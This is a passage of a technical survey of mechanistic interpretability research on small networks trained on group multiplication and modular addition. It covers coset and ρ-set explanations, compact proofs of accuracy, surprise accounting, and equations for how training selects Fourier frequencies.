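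The 120 permutations form a group, called S₅. This means that composition is associative, one permutation (the identity) changes nothing, and every permutation c has an inverse c⁻¹ that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 also form a group, with addition modulo p as the operation. A network can therefore learn S₅ in the same format as modular addition. It takes one-hot vectors for a and b and outputs 120 logits, and the logit for c = ab should be the largest.

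A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The 5 × 5 permutation matrices are one example, and the shift matrices are another. Every permutation matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so it acts separately on the line through that vector and on the four-dimensional space of vectors whose entries add to zero. On the four-dimensional space, the permutations become 4 × 4 matrices. These form the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that the matrices do not split into smaller blocks. S₅ has seven irreducible representations. The simplest apart from the trivial one is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. For addition modulo p, each frequency gives an irreducible representation in which ρ(a) rotates the plane by ωa.

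The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a permutation matrix, this is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than that number. The identity therefore has the largest trace. For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, which is largest when θ = 0.

### Matrix products or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them in the hidden layer, and give each candidate c the logit tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where tr is the trace. This logit is largest at c = ab. For modular addition it equals 2 cos ω(a+b−c), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer is a special case.

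The main evidence came from a network with 128 ReLU neurons trained on S₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices. Of the neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two were never active. Removing the entries of the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons' output raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups.

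The weak point in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was how the network multiplies matrices. They worked out how ReLU forms the product only for one-dimensional representations, and the entries of ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' output.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign representation. They explained the neurons using cosets instead. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. In this example, the cosets divide the 120 permutations in S₅ into five sets, either by where they send object 1 or by which object they bring to place 1, depending on the side of multiplication.

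One of their examples is a neuron that detects whether ab sends object 5 to place 1. This happens if b sends object 5 to some place m, and a then moves whatever is at m to place 1. The neuron stores a number for each possible m:

| Place m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from a, if a fills place 1 from m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from b, if b sends object 5 to m | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

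If both permutations use the same m, the inputs cancel. Of the 25 pairs of m values, five give zero, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one. ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, but a second neuron with the opposite signs detects them. Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only if ab sends object 5 to place 1. When either neuron fires, it counts against every candidate permutation that sends object 5 to place 1. The network can identify a permutation by ruling out combinations of object and place, of which there are 25.

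Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on permutations of six objects. In over 99% of the neurons the inputs clustered by coset, usually with almost no variation within one. They then altered the networks trained on S₅ to test the mechanism:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
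| Reverse the sign of the input from a only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

They argued that the matrix account does not predict either the clustering or the benefit of the absolute value. They also offered an explanation for the logits that Chughtai and colleagues had measured. Suppose the logit of c counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. These cosets correspond to the objects that ab and c send to the same place, which are the objects that c⁻¹ab fixes. The count is therefore the trace of the permutation matrix of c⁻¹ab, which is one more than its trace in the standard representation. The two explanations predict the same logits up to a constant, so fitting the logits cannot show which is right.

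The integers modulo a prime, under addition, have no subgroups except {0} and the whole group, so McCracken and colleagues have to use approximate cosets for this group instead of exact ones.

### How the neurons fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Subtracting from each of the five coordinate vectors its part along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves five evenly spaced vectors v₁ to v₅ in four dimensions. The standard representation ρ permutes these vectors. If a sends i to j, then ρ(a) sends vᵢ to vⱼ. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes.

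In their account, a network has one neuron (or a few that act as one) for every ordered pair of vectors vⱼ and vᵢ. All these neurons share a fixed direction u. Up to scale, a neuron's weights are

for a: vⱼ · ρ(a)u
for b: −u · ρ(b)vᵢ
for c: −vⱼ · ρ(c)vᵢ.

Let s_m = u · v_m. If a fills place j from place m, the neuron's input from a is s_m. If b sends object i to place m, its input from b is −s_m. This is the coset neuron again, with s₁ to s₅ as its stored numbers, but here all 25 neurons share the same five numbers, and the output weights follow from the same vectors.

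For the standard representation, adding up the 25 neurons takes only a few lines. The product vⱼ · ρ(c)vᵢ is 4/5 if c sends i to j, and −1/5 otherwise, so the logit becomes

logit[c] = constant − Σ_m ReLU(s_g(m) − s_m), with g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹,

where g(m) is the place to which g sends m. If c = ab, then g is the identity and every term in the sum is zero. For any other c, g rearranges the five numbers without changing their total. If the numbers are all different, some must go up, so the sum is positive and the logit is lower. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the example, the correct answer scores 8, the closest wrong answers 6, and the average candidate 0.

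The formula also accounts for the absolute-value experiment. Because the increases and decreases in a rearrangement cancel, Σ|s_g(m) − s_m| is twice the sum with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every margin, which roughly squares a small loss. Squaring the ReLU loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the loss measured with the absolute value.

Wu and colleagues also use ρ-sets to explain why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

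Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. But those two properties do not determine how the neurons work together. The coset account does not specify which numbers a neuron stores or how large its output weights are, and the matrix account does not explain how the ReLU step works.

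### Compact proofs

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns an explanation into a computer program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The record of the program's run then proves a lower bound on the accuracy. The quality of the proof depends on how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much calculation the proof needs.

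Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but it takes the most computation. A guarantee that accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation but is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a bound fairly close to the true accuracy with much less computation than checking every input. Gross and colleagues showed this for small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that treated the network's pathways separately needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. With 2²¹ operations, the guarantee fell to 70.2%.

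The guarantee shrinks because a proof must assume that anything the explanation omits does as much damage as possible. An ablation only replaces the omitted part with zero or an average. In a proof, small unexplained errors in several components can add up until the bound guarantees nothing, even if those errors hardly affect the real network.

The program that Wu and colleagues wrote for S₅ works in four steps:

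1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, using the real network's weights as a guide.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin. Because the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one pair is enough.
3. It bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

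They applied it to 100 trained networks, all 100% accurate. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

In many networks with poor bounds, the direction u varied from neuron to neuron, or some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. The ρ-set explanation is false for these networks, although they also use single representations and cluster by coset. For the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

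These results favour the ρ-set account, but only for about half of the networks. They do not refute the coset account, because a bound of 0% can also result from translating an explanation into a program too cautiously, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested the original evidence more directly by repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset mechanism. The results went in the same direction, so the original interventions were weak support for the coset account.

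### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the hidden layer of modular addition networks, which Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. They trained transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and studied one closely. Its key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. The output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ, and the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

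Because attention averages the two inputs, a neuron with phase φ receives

½cos(ωa + φ) + ½cos(ωb + φ) = cos(ω(a−b)/2) cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for all neurons of this frequency. ReLU lets its size pass through as a multiplier, |cos(ω(a−b)/2)|, and only its sign stays inside. Apart from this multiplier, the neurons contribute

Σ_m w_m ReLU[±cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ_m)] cos(ωc + 2φ_m)

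to the logit of c, where w_m combines the neuron's input and output amplitudes.

Yip and colleagues interpret this sum as numerical integration, the method of finding the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its width is proportional to w_m and its height is the value of the curve at φ_m. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches a multiple of

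∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos ω(a+b−c),

with φ running once around the circle, from −π to π.

To derive this, substitute θ = φ + ω(a+b)/2. The integral still covers one full turn, and the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − ω(a+b−c)). By the rule for differences of angles, the integral equals

cos ω(a+b−c) ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ dθ + sin ω(a+b−c) ∫ ReLU[cos θ] sin 2θ dθ.

The last integral is zero because the contributions from θ and −θ cancel. In the first, ReLU removes everything outside −π/2 to π/2, which leaves

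∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

A minus sign inside ReLU makes no difference, because it is equivalent to shifting φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn. Restoring the multiplier gives, up to scale, |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| cos ω(a+b−c), which is the logit of the pizza algorithm. The angle is therefore doubled by output phases that are twice the input phases, not by a separate mechanism in the hidden layer.

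### Bounding the error for p = 59

A real network has finitely many rectangles of unequal width, so its sum differs from the integral. To bound the difference, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into ½x and ½|x|. The first part integrates to zero, so they bound the error for the second. The curve is then

h(φ) = |cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)| cos(ωc + 2φ),

and its slope is never steeper than 2. At a distance δ from φ_m, the curve can therefore differ from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2δ. Adding up these allowances, plus one for the small differences between ψ and 2φ, takes a single pass through the neurons. The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so the result covers all 205,379 combinations at once.

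The table gives the errors relative to the average size of the integral. An error of 100% would be no better than assuming that the neurons contribute nothing.

| Frequency | k = 12 | k = 18 | k = 21 | k = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proven bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are informative but 11 to 16 times too large. In the network, a rectangle that is too high partly cancels a nearby one that is too low, but the proof has to treat all errors as having the same sign. Splitting ReLU also matters, because without the split the bound at k = 12 is 0.55, which is uninformative when the integral averages only 0.42.

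These bounds apply to the output of the hidden layer and do not guarantee any level of accuracy. They also leave out several smaller influences on the logits: the neurons' constant offsets, the path that bypasses the hidden layer, the contribution of the "=" token, and what remains of the ½x part when the phases are not perfectly even. Yip and colleagues list these as future work. Wu and colleagues' proofs cover a simpler network but guarantee correct answers.

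Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same dominant frequency. These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82% of them. For that 82%, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for an estimate of zero. The account therefore holds for most of the networks, but not all.

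### How secondary frequencies repair the weak cases

The integral leads to the pizza formula, but that formula explained only 86% of the variance in the main network's logits. The clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(ω(a−b)/2)|, explained 98%. When Yip and colleagues kept only the ½|x| part of each neuron, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The part of the logits that the pizza formula had missed must therefore have passed through the ½x part.

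They traced it to a second, weaker wave in the input of most neurons. It has twice the neuron's main frequency and the phase 2φ + π. For k = 22 it appears at frequency 15, because 44 and 15 describe the same pair of waves modulo 59. Averaged over the two inputs, this wave is

−cos ω(a−b) cos(ω(a+b) + 2φ).

Its phase already contains 2φ, so it matches the output weights without any doubling. Multiplying by cos(ωc + 2φ) and integrating the ½x part gives

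−(π/2) cos ω(a−b) cos ω(a+b−c).

This term has the same form as the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found in Model A, which make up for the weak signal when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. If the extra term is 0.42 times as strong as the main one, for example, the factor in front of cos ω(a+b−c) varies between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. A network built on the pizza's integral can therefore produce logits that look like a clock's.

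Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons that create the weakness also correct it. Across their networks, the second-strongest wave had twice the main frequency in about 84% of the neurons.

### Checking every step of an explanation

Compact proofs test whether an explanation accounts for a network's answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions for whether its intermediate steps are right as well. They treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. One set of functions translates the network's activity into the program's values, and another translates back. Four axioms then require agreement on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

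| | Compare the internal values | Put the program's values into the network and compare the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program from the start up to each step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| Test each step separately | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

Axioms 1 and 3 are included because errors can accumulate, so the program as a whole can diverge from the network even when each step looks accurate on its own.

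Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to Nanda and colleagues' transformer for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for Axioms 1 and 3. The check found no mismatches, and the upper confidence limit on ε was 0.000335, consistent with testing about 8,900 pairs without a failure.

This result depends on what counts as a match. The middle step of the explanation produces cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b) for five frequencies. Palumbo and colleagues treated two sets of these values as equal if they had the same effect on all later steps. When they instead required the values to agree after rounding to one decimal place, ε rose to 1. The explanation predicts the network's answers but not the values in its hidden layer, even to one decimal place. The stricter test is harsh, since one deviating number out of ten is enough to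 fail it. The lenient test ignores any difference that does not change later steps, so it adds little to a test of the answers.

Their second case shows that testing only a network's answers can favor the less accurate description of its neurons. They trained a transformer to decide whether logical formulas with five variables can be true, and compared two descriptions of its neurons. Replacing the neurons with the simpler description changed the network's answers on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the more detailed one. But the simpler description was wrong about which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with up to 18% for the detailed one.

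### What full understanding would require

The Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs can scale to large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including accidental ones, and that it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, mathematicians cannot prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random gives that estimate. The center therefore looks for estimates that assume there is no structure beyond what has already been pointed out.

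In January 2026, the center released a collection of small networks as test cases. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights) and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network the center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and it failed to understand that one to the same degree.

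These numbers are so low because Hilton's standard requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's loss by deduction from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. One way to judge the estimate is to compare its accuracy with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Hilton (2026) recommended this as a practical intermediate target in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

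The criterion for full understanding is stricter and uses what the center calls surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how many coincidences the explanation relies on and how surprising the network's behaviour remains once the explanation is known. The center illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE:

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
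|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which favours TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit, because the output could have been TRUE or FALSE. The last explanation uses 23 bits for 23 matching details in the gates and leaves nothing to chance. For a trained network, full understanding means bringing the total down to the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. That number measures how strongly training favoured this network over the alternatives. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows such an explanation to be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

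Hilton cites the studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues as earlier attempts at full understanding, but considers the field far from achieving it for the new collection. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has about 226,000 weights, some 7,000 times as many as the 32-parameter network, so the number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable test case. The shifts determine which waves to look for before training, the weights repeat the same pattern across hundreds of neurons, and the full table of inputs is small enough to check. By contrast, the 432-parameter network reads ten real numbers, so no one can try every input. Even for modular addition, the explanations fall short of Hilton's standard. Yip and colleagues bound the error of one layer but do not estimate the network's loss, and Nanda and colleagues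 measure the loss by running the network.

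## Equations for how training selects frequencies

Wave-shaped weights solve modular addition, and in wide networks of squaring neurons they give the largest possible margin. These facts don't explain how gradient descent turns random initial weights into waves. He et al. study this in the first part of training, when the weights are still small enough for a few differential equations to describe each neuron.

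### One neuron with one frequency

Their theory covers the two-layer squaring network with shared input weights, under gradient flow without weight decay on the loss summed over all p² pairs. Because the initial weights are tiny, every logit starts close to zero and the softmax gives each candidate a probability of about 1/p. To first order, the loss is then

L ≈ p² log p − Σ_{a,b} (logit of a+b − average logit).

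Training therefore begins by raising the correct logits above the average. The sum is proportional to the average margin that Morwani and colleagues start their proof with. Each neuron adds its own term to the sum, so the neurons do not yet influence one another.

Consider a neuron with input weights α cos(ωj + φ) and output weights β cos(ωc + ψ). Its output weights average to zero, so its term is

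M = Σ_{a,b} β cos(ω(a+b) + ψ) · [α cos(ωa + φ) + α cos(ωb + φ)]².

Expanding the square gives two squared cosines and a cross term. The squared cosines contribute nothing, because each depends on only one input and the output weights sum to zero as the other input varies. The cross term leads to a product of three cosines, which averages ¼ cos(2φ − ψ) over all pairs. With D = 2φ − ψ for the misalignment between the two layers, the result is

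M = ½ p²α²β cos D.

Gradient flow moves the weights in the direction in which M rises fastest. Changing the amplitude by dα moves the p input weights by a total squared distance of (p/2) dα², and changing the phase by dφ moves them by (p/2) α² dφ². The same holds for β and ψ. Each amplitude therefore changes at 2/p times the derivative of M, and each phase at that rate divided by its squared amplitude:

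dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt = pα² cos D
dφ/dt = −2pβ sin D
dψ/dt = p(α²/β) sin D.

Subtracting the last line from twice the third gives the equation for the misalignment:

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign before α²/β. Its appendix has the plus sign, which the two phase equations require.)

The factor in brackets is always positive, so D moves towards zero from either side. A misalignment of exactly half a turn would stay fixed, but random initial weights have zero probability of producing one. The neuron therefore approaches ψ = 2φ. When every neuron satisfies this relation, their cosines for the correct sum all have the same phase.

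### Why growth and alignment reinforce each other

Both amplitudes grow in proportion to cos D, so a well-aligned neuron grows fastest. Alignment in turn speeds up as the amplitudes grow. Two quantities stay constant throughout:

α² − 2β² and α²β sin D.

The first quantity, α² − 2β², is constant because α² and 2β² both change at the rate 4pα²β cos D. The second, α²β sin D, is constant because α²β grows at the relative rate p(4β + α²/β) cos D and sin D shrinks at the same relative rate. With the misprinted minus sign, the second quantity would not be constant.

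Suppose both amplitudes start at the same small value κ, and let R = β/κ be the growth of the output amplitude. The two constants then give

sin D = sin D₀ / (R(2R² − 1)),

where D₀ is the initial misalignment. A neuron that starts a quarter turn out of alignment is only 4.1 degrees out when its output amplitude has doubled, and 1.1 degrees when it has tripled. Alignment therefore happens while the weights are still small, within a time of order 1/(pκ).

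If D₀ is more than 90 degrees, cos D is negative at first, and both amplitudes shrink until D falls to 90 degrees. Starting from 170 degrees, the output amplitude falls by about a fifth and the input amplitude by about half. Both then grow back through the same values and return to κ when D reaches 10 degrees.

The equations also help explain why the phases of a trained network spread evenly around the circle, which they must do for the unwanted waves to cancel. How far φ moves depends on the amplitudes and D₀, but not on the initial φ. He et al. prove that if the initial phases are independent and uniform, the final φ is uniform too.

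### Competition between frequencies

A neuron with random weights contains every frequency. Its term M is a sum of expressions of the form ½p²α²β cos D, one per frequency, because products of terms with different frequencies average to zero over the full table. Each frequency follows its own copy of the equations. He et al. compare the result to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its initial amplitudes and misalignment.

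An aligned frequency with α = √2 β shows how the lottery works. The equation for β becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², with the solution

β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t).

This grows faster than an exponential and reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(2pβ₀). Now take two such frequencies in one neuron, one with a starting amplitude 10% larger than the other:

| Growth of the stronger | Growth of the weaker | Ratio of their amplitudes |
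|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| infinite | 11 | infinite |

If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. The 10% lead is realistic because, with normally distributed weights and 56 frequencies (as for p = 113), the largest input amplitude is typically about 10% larger than the next.

Misalignment also delays a frequency's growth. For frequencies that start with α = β, solving the equations shows that a frequency a quarter turn out of alignment diverges about 21% later than an aligned one. Starting with amplitudes 17% smaller would cause the same delay. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, then with high probability the least misaligned one comes to dominate within a time of order log p/(pκ), up to further logarithmic factors. In their simulations with unequal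 amplitudes, the winning frequency typically began with both a comparatively large amplitude and a small misalignment.

The approximation fails before any weight reaches infinity, because it assumes that the network still gives every candidate a probability near 1/p. For p = 23, 512 neurons and starting amplitudes of 0.02, the three-peak formula for the logits gives a margin of about 1 once the output amplitudes have grown roughly eightfold. At that point a frequency with a 10% head start leads by a ratio of only 1.8. The theory needs small initial weights because they leave more room for growth, which lets the leading frequency get further ahead. He and colleagues also prove their error bounds only for growth by a constant factor, and only for neurons that start with a single frequency. The leading frequency did go on to dominate in their simulations, but these equations do not describe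 that final stage.

### Deriving the waves from the training data

Wang and colleagues object that this analysis presupposes its answer, since it splits the weights into waves before training begins. Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves, so the split assumes nothing about the weights, but someone who did not already know about the waves would have no reason to choose this basis over another. Wang and colleagues therefore start from the training data and ask which basis separates the equations.

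The network has separate input weights for a and b. For one neuron, let u, v and w be its lists of weights for a, b and c. Expanding the gradient of the loss for small weights shows that the training data affect it only through conditional probabilities, called probability signatures. One signature gives the probability of each label c among the training examples with first number a. In modular addition this is 1/p for every c, because knowing a alone doesn't help predict the sum. The corresponding terms in the gradient cancel.

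The first signature that carries information is joint. For each a, it is the p × p table

Φ_a[b, c] = probability that an example with first number a has second number b and label c.

On the full addition table, this is 1/p if c = a+b and 0 otherwise, so Φ_a is a shift matrix divided by p, up to swapping rows and columns. The leading part of the gradient flow for the weight u[a] is

du[a]/dt = const · [(1/p) Σ_b v[b] w[a+b] − (average of v)(average of w)] − λu[a].

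The sum equals wᵀS^a v, where S is the shift by one. All shifts have the Fourier waves as their common eigenvectors, so writing u, v and w in those waves separates the equations. For one frequency, let x = αe^{iφ}, y = α′e^{iφ′} and z = βe^{iψ} hold the amplitude and phase of the three lists. Then

dx/dt = C z ȳ − λx
dy/dt = C z x̄ − λy
dz/dt = C x y − λz,

where the bar reverses the sign of the phase and C is a constant. No other frequency appears. The phases approach φ + φ′ = ψ, which becomes ψ = 2φ when the two inputs share their weights.

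The constant C contains the second derivative of the activation function at zero, so the theory predicts that training will fail if that derivative is zero. Wang and colleagues tested this at p = 113. With a linear activation, the network could hardly fit even its training examples. With tanh, whose second derivative is also zero there, accuracy on unseen pairs was very low. Squaring and ReLU both generalised well at suitable levels of weight decay, but ReLU's success does not confirm the expansion, because ReLU has no derivative at zero.

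The leading term also had cosine similarities of about 0.9 or higher with the full gradients. In a smaller test with p = 7 and 50 GELU neurons, the real network and a simplified one that keeps only the leading term were trained from the same initial weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency. Of these, 93% settled on the frequency predicted by the simplified network, compared with about a third expected from guessing among the three frequencies.

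### Weight decay as a survival threshold

The same equations show what weight decay does at this stage. Suppose the three lists have equal amplitudes r at some frequency and are aligned. Then

dr/dt = Cr² − λr,

so the amplitude grows if r starts above λ/C and shrinks if it starts below. For unequal amplitudes and phases, Wang and colleagues state the condition in terms of time. If a frequency would diverge at time s* without weight decay, it still diverges with it as long as s* < C/λ. The threshold is the same for every neuron, while s* depends on the neuron's random initial weights.

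This would explain why the run with λ = 0.001 did not converge. With so much weight decay, no frequency in any neuron passes the threshold, and all weights shrink towards zero. The threshold alone does not explain the pure memorisation at λ = 0, because memorising part of a table with some random labels involves terms that the equations for the full, clean table leave out.

Wang and colleagues looked for the threshold in individual neurons by plotting the total size of each neuron's weights against the share of squared strength at its strongest frequency. Most of the 2,000 neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew, and those that newly grew all had most of their strength at one frequency. The three lists of such a neuron tended to share that frequency, with phases close to φ + φ′ = ψ. They then separated the growth caused by the loss from the shrinkage caused by weight decay, for the 100 neurons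 with the purest frequencies and the 100 with the least pure. Growth was concentrated in the pure neurons and coincided with the rise in accuracy.

### What random labels do to early training

Randomizing some of the labels tests whether the statistics of the training data control the early dynamics. If a fraction ν of the labels is random, the random part has no systematic direction, and the expected leading term is 1 − ν times the one for clean data. With a tenth of the labels random, the waves should still form, but slightly more slowly. Wang and colleagues found that the clean examples supplied almost all of the growth in the neurons with the purest frequencies.

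Early in training, however, the loss fell faster on the randomly labelled examples than on the clean ones at almost every noise level tested. This is surprising because the random labels follow no rule. The proposed explanation depends on examples that share an input. Two examples with the same first number activate similar neurons, so a training step that raises the logit of a label on one also raises it on the other. This helps both if their labels are the same.

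In a clean addition table, two examples with the same first number never have the same label, but they can if either label is random. On the full table, an example with a random label shares its label and one of its inputs with 2(1 − 1/p) others on average, and a clean example does so with 2ν(1 − 1/p). For p = 113 and ν = 0.1, these averages are 1.98 and 0.20.

Wang and colleagues checked this in two further experiments. In the first, they replaced the random labels with labels from a different table in which each label also appears once in every row and column. Each example can then coincide only with examples from the other table, so examples in the smaller group have more partners. The theory predicts that the loss on the smaller group falls first, and the training curves matched this prediction.

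The second experiment mixed multiplication modulo 59, 60 and 61 in one training set. Because 60 has many divisors, answers repeat within rows of its multiplication table; for example, 5 × 15 and 13 × 15 both give 15 modulo 60. The loss fell much faster on the examples modulo 60. These results support the account of the first phase of training, but a fast early fall in loss does little to predict which examples the network will eventually get right.

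### Whether one-hot inputs build in the waves

One might still object that the one-hot encoding already supplies the waves. It puts the p numbers in p interchangeable positions, which a cyclic shift only permutes, and the Fourier basis is the natural one for anything that cyclic shifts leave unchanged. Wang and colleagues also use one-hot inputs, so on this view their derivation recovers structure that was already in the encoding.

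One-hot inputs have too much symmetry to favour waves. Any rearrangement of the p numbers, not only a cyclic shift, just reorders the one-hot vectors and leaves the distribution of independent random weights unchanged. This symmetry separates the average of a list from everything else, but it does not distinguish one frequency from another or a wave from a random pattern. The labels reduce the p! possible rearrangements to those compatible with addition. If someone renamed the numbers at random and relabelled the addition table to match, the network would learn waves in the original order.

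Changing the labels while keeping the same kind of input tests this directly. Wang and colleagues trained their network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit, giving 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree. The joint signatures are again permutation matrices that commute, but their common eigenvectors are lists of +1s and −1s, known as the Hadamard basis. Entry v of eigenvector u is +1 if the number of positions where u and v both have a binary 1 is even, and −1 otherwise.

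The theory therefore predicts sign patterns instead of cosine waves. During training, neurons whose three lists agreed on one such pattern appeared and grew. Both tasks used one-hot inputs, so the difference must come from the labels. The control with a random table also supports this, since Liu found noise in the weights and no waves.

The objection is right that the derivation has a limit, since it uses one-hot inputs, which contain no structure that could compete with the labels. If the inputs already placed some numbers closer together than others, that structure would also affect the gradient.

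### Learning frequencies one at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) represents the number *a* by a fixed list of *p* numbers, called the template, shifted by *a* places. The network receives the shifted templates for *a* and *b* and must produce the template shifted by *a* + *b* places. One-hot encoding is the special case in which the template is e₀.

Their method approximates gradient flow from very small weights by alternating between two steps. It calls a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output and active afterwards. Let r be the residual, the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet produced. The usefulness of a dormant neuron with weights θ is

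utility(θ) = average over all inputs of ⟨output of the neuron, r⟩.

In the first step, each dormant neuron separately turns its weights in the direction that raises its utility, while the loss hardly changes. For a squaring neuron, the direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to their size, and their size changes at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small neuron turns long before it grows. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active. In the second step, all active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new residual, and the process repeats. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau during each first step and a drop during each second step.

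For modular addition with squaring neurons, the utility splits by frequency, as M does. Kunin and colleagues prove that it is highest when all three lists of weights are cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency, with equal amplitudes and matching phases, and that it has no other local maxima. They assume that a group of neurons at this frequency activates together, and show that six such neurons are enough to reproduce that part of the target exactly. The new residual is the old one without that frequency, so the next group learns the second-strongest frequency, and so on.

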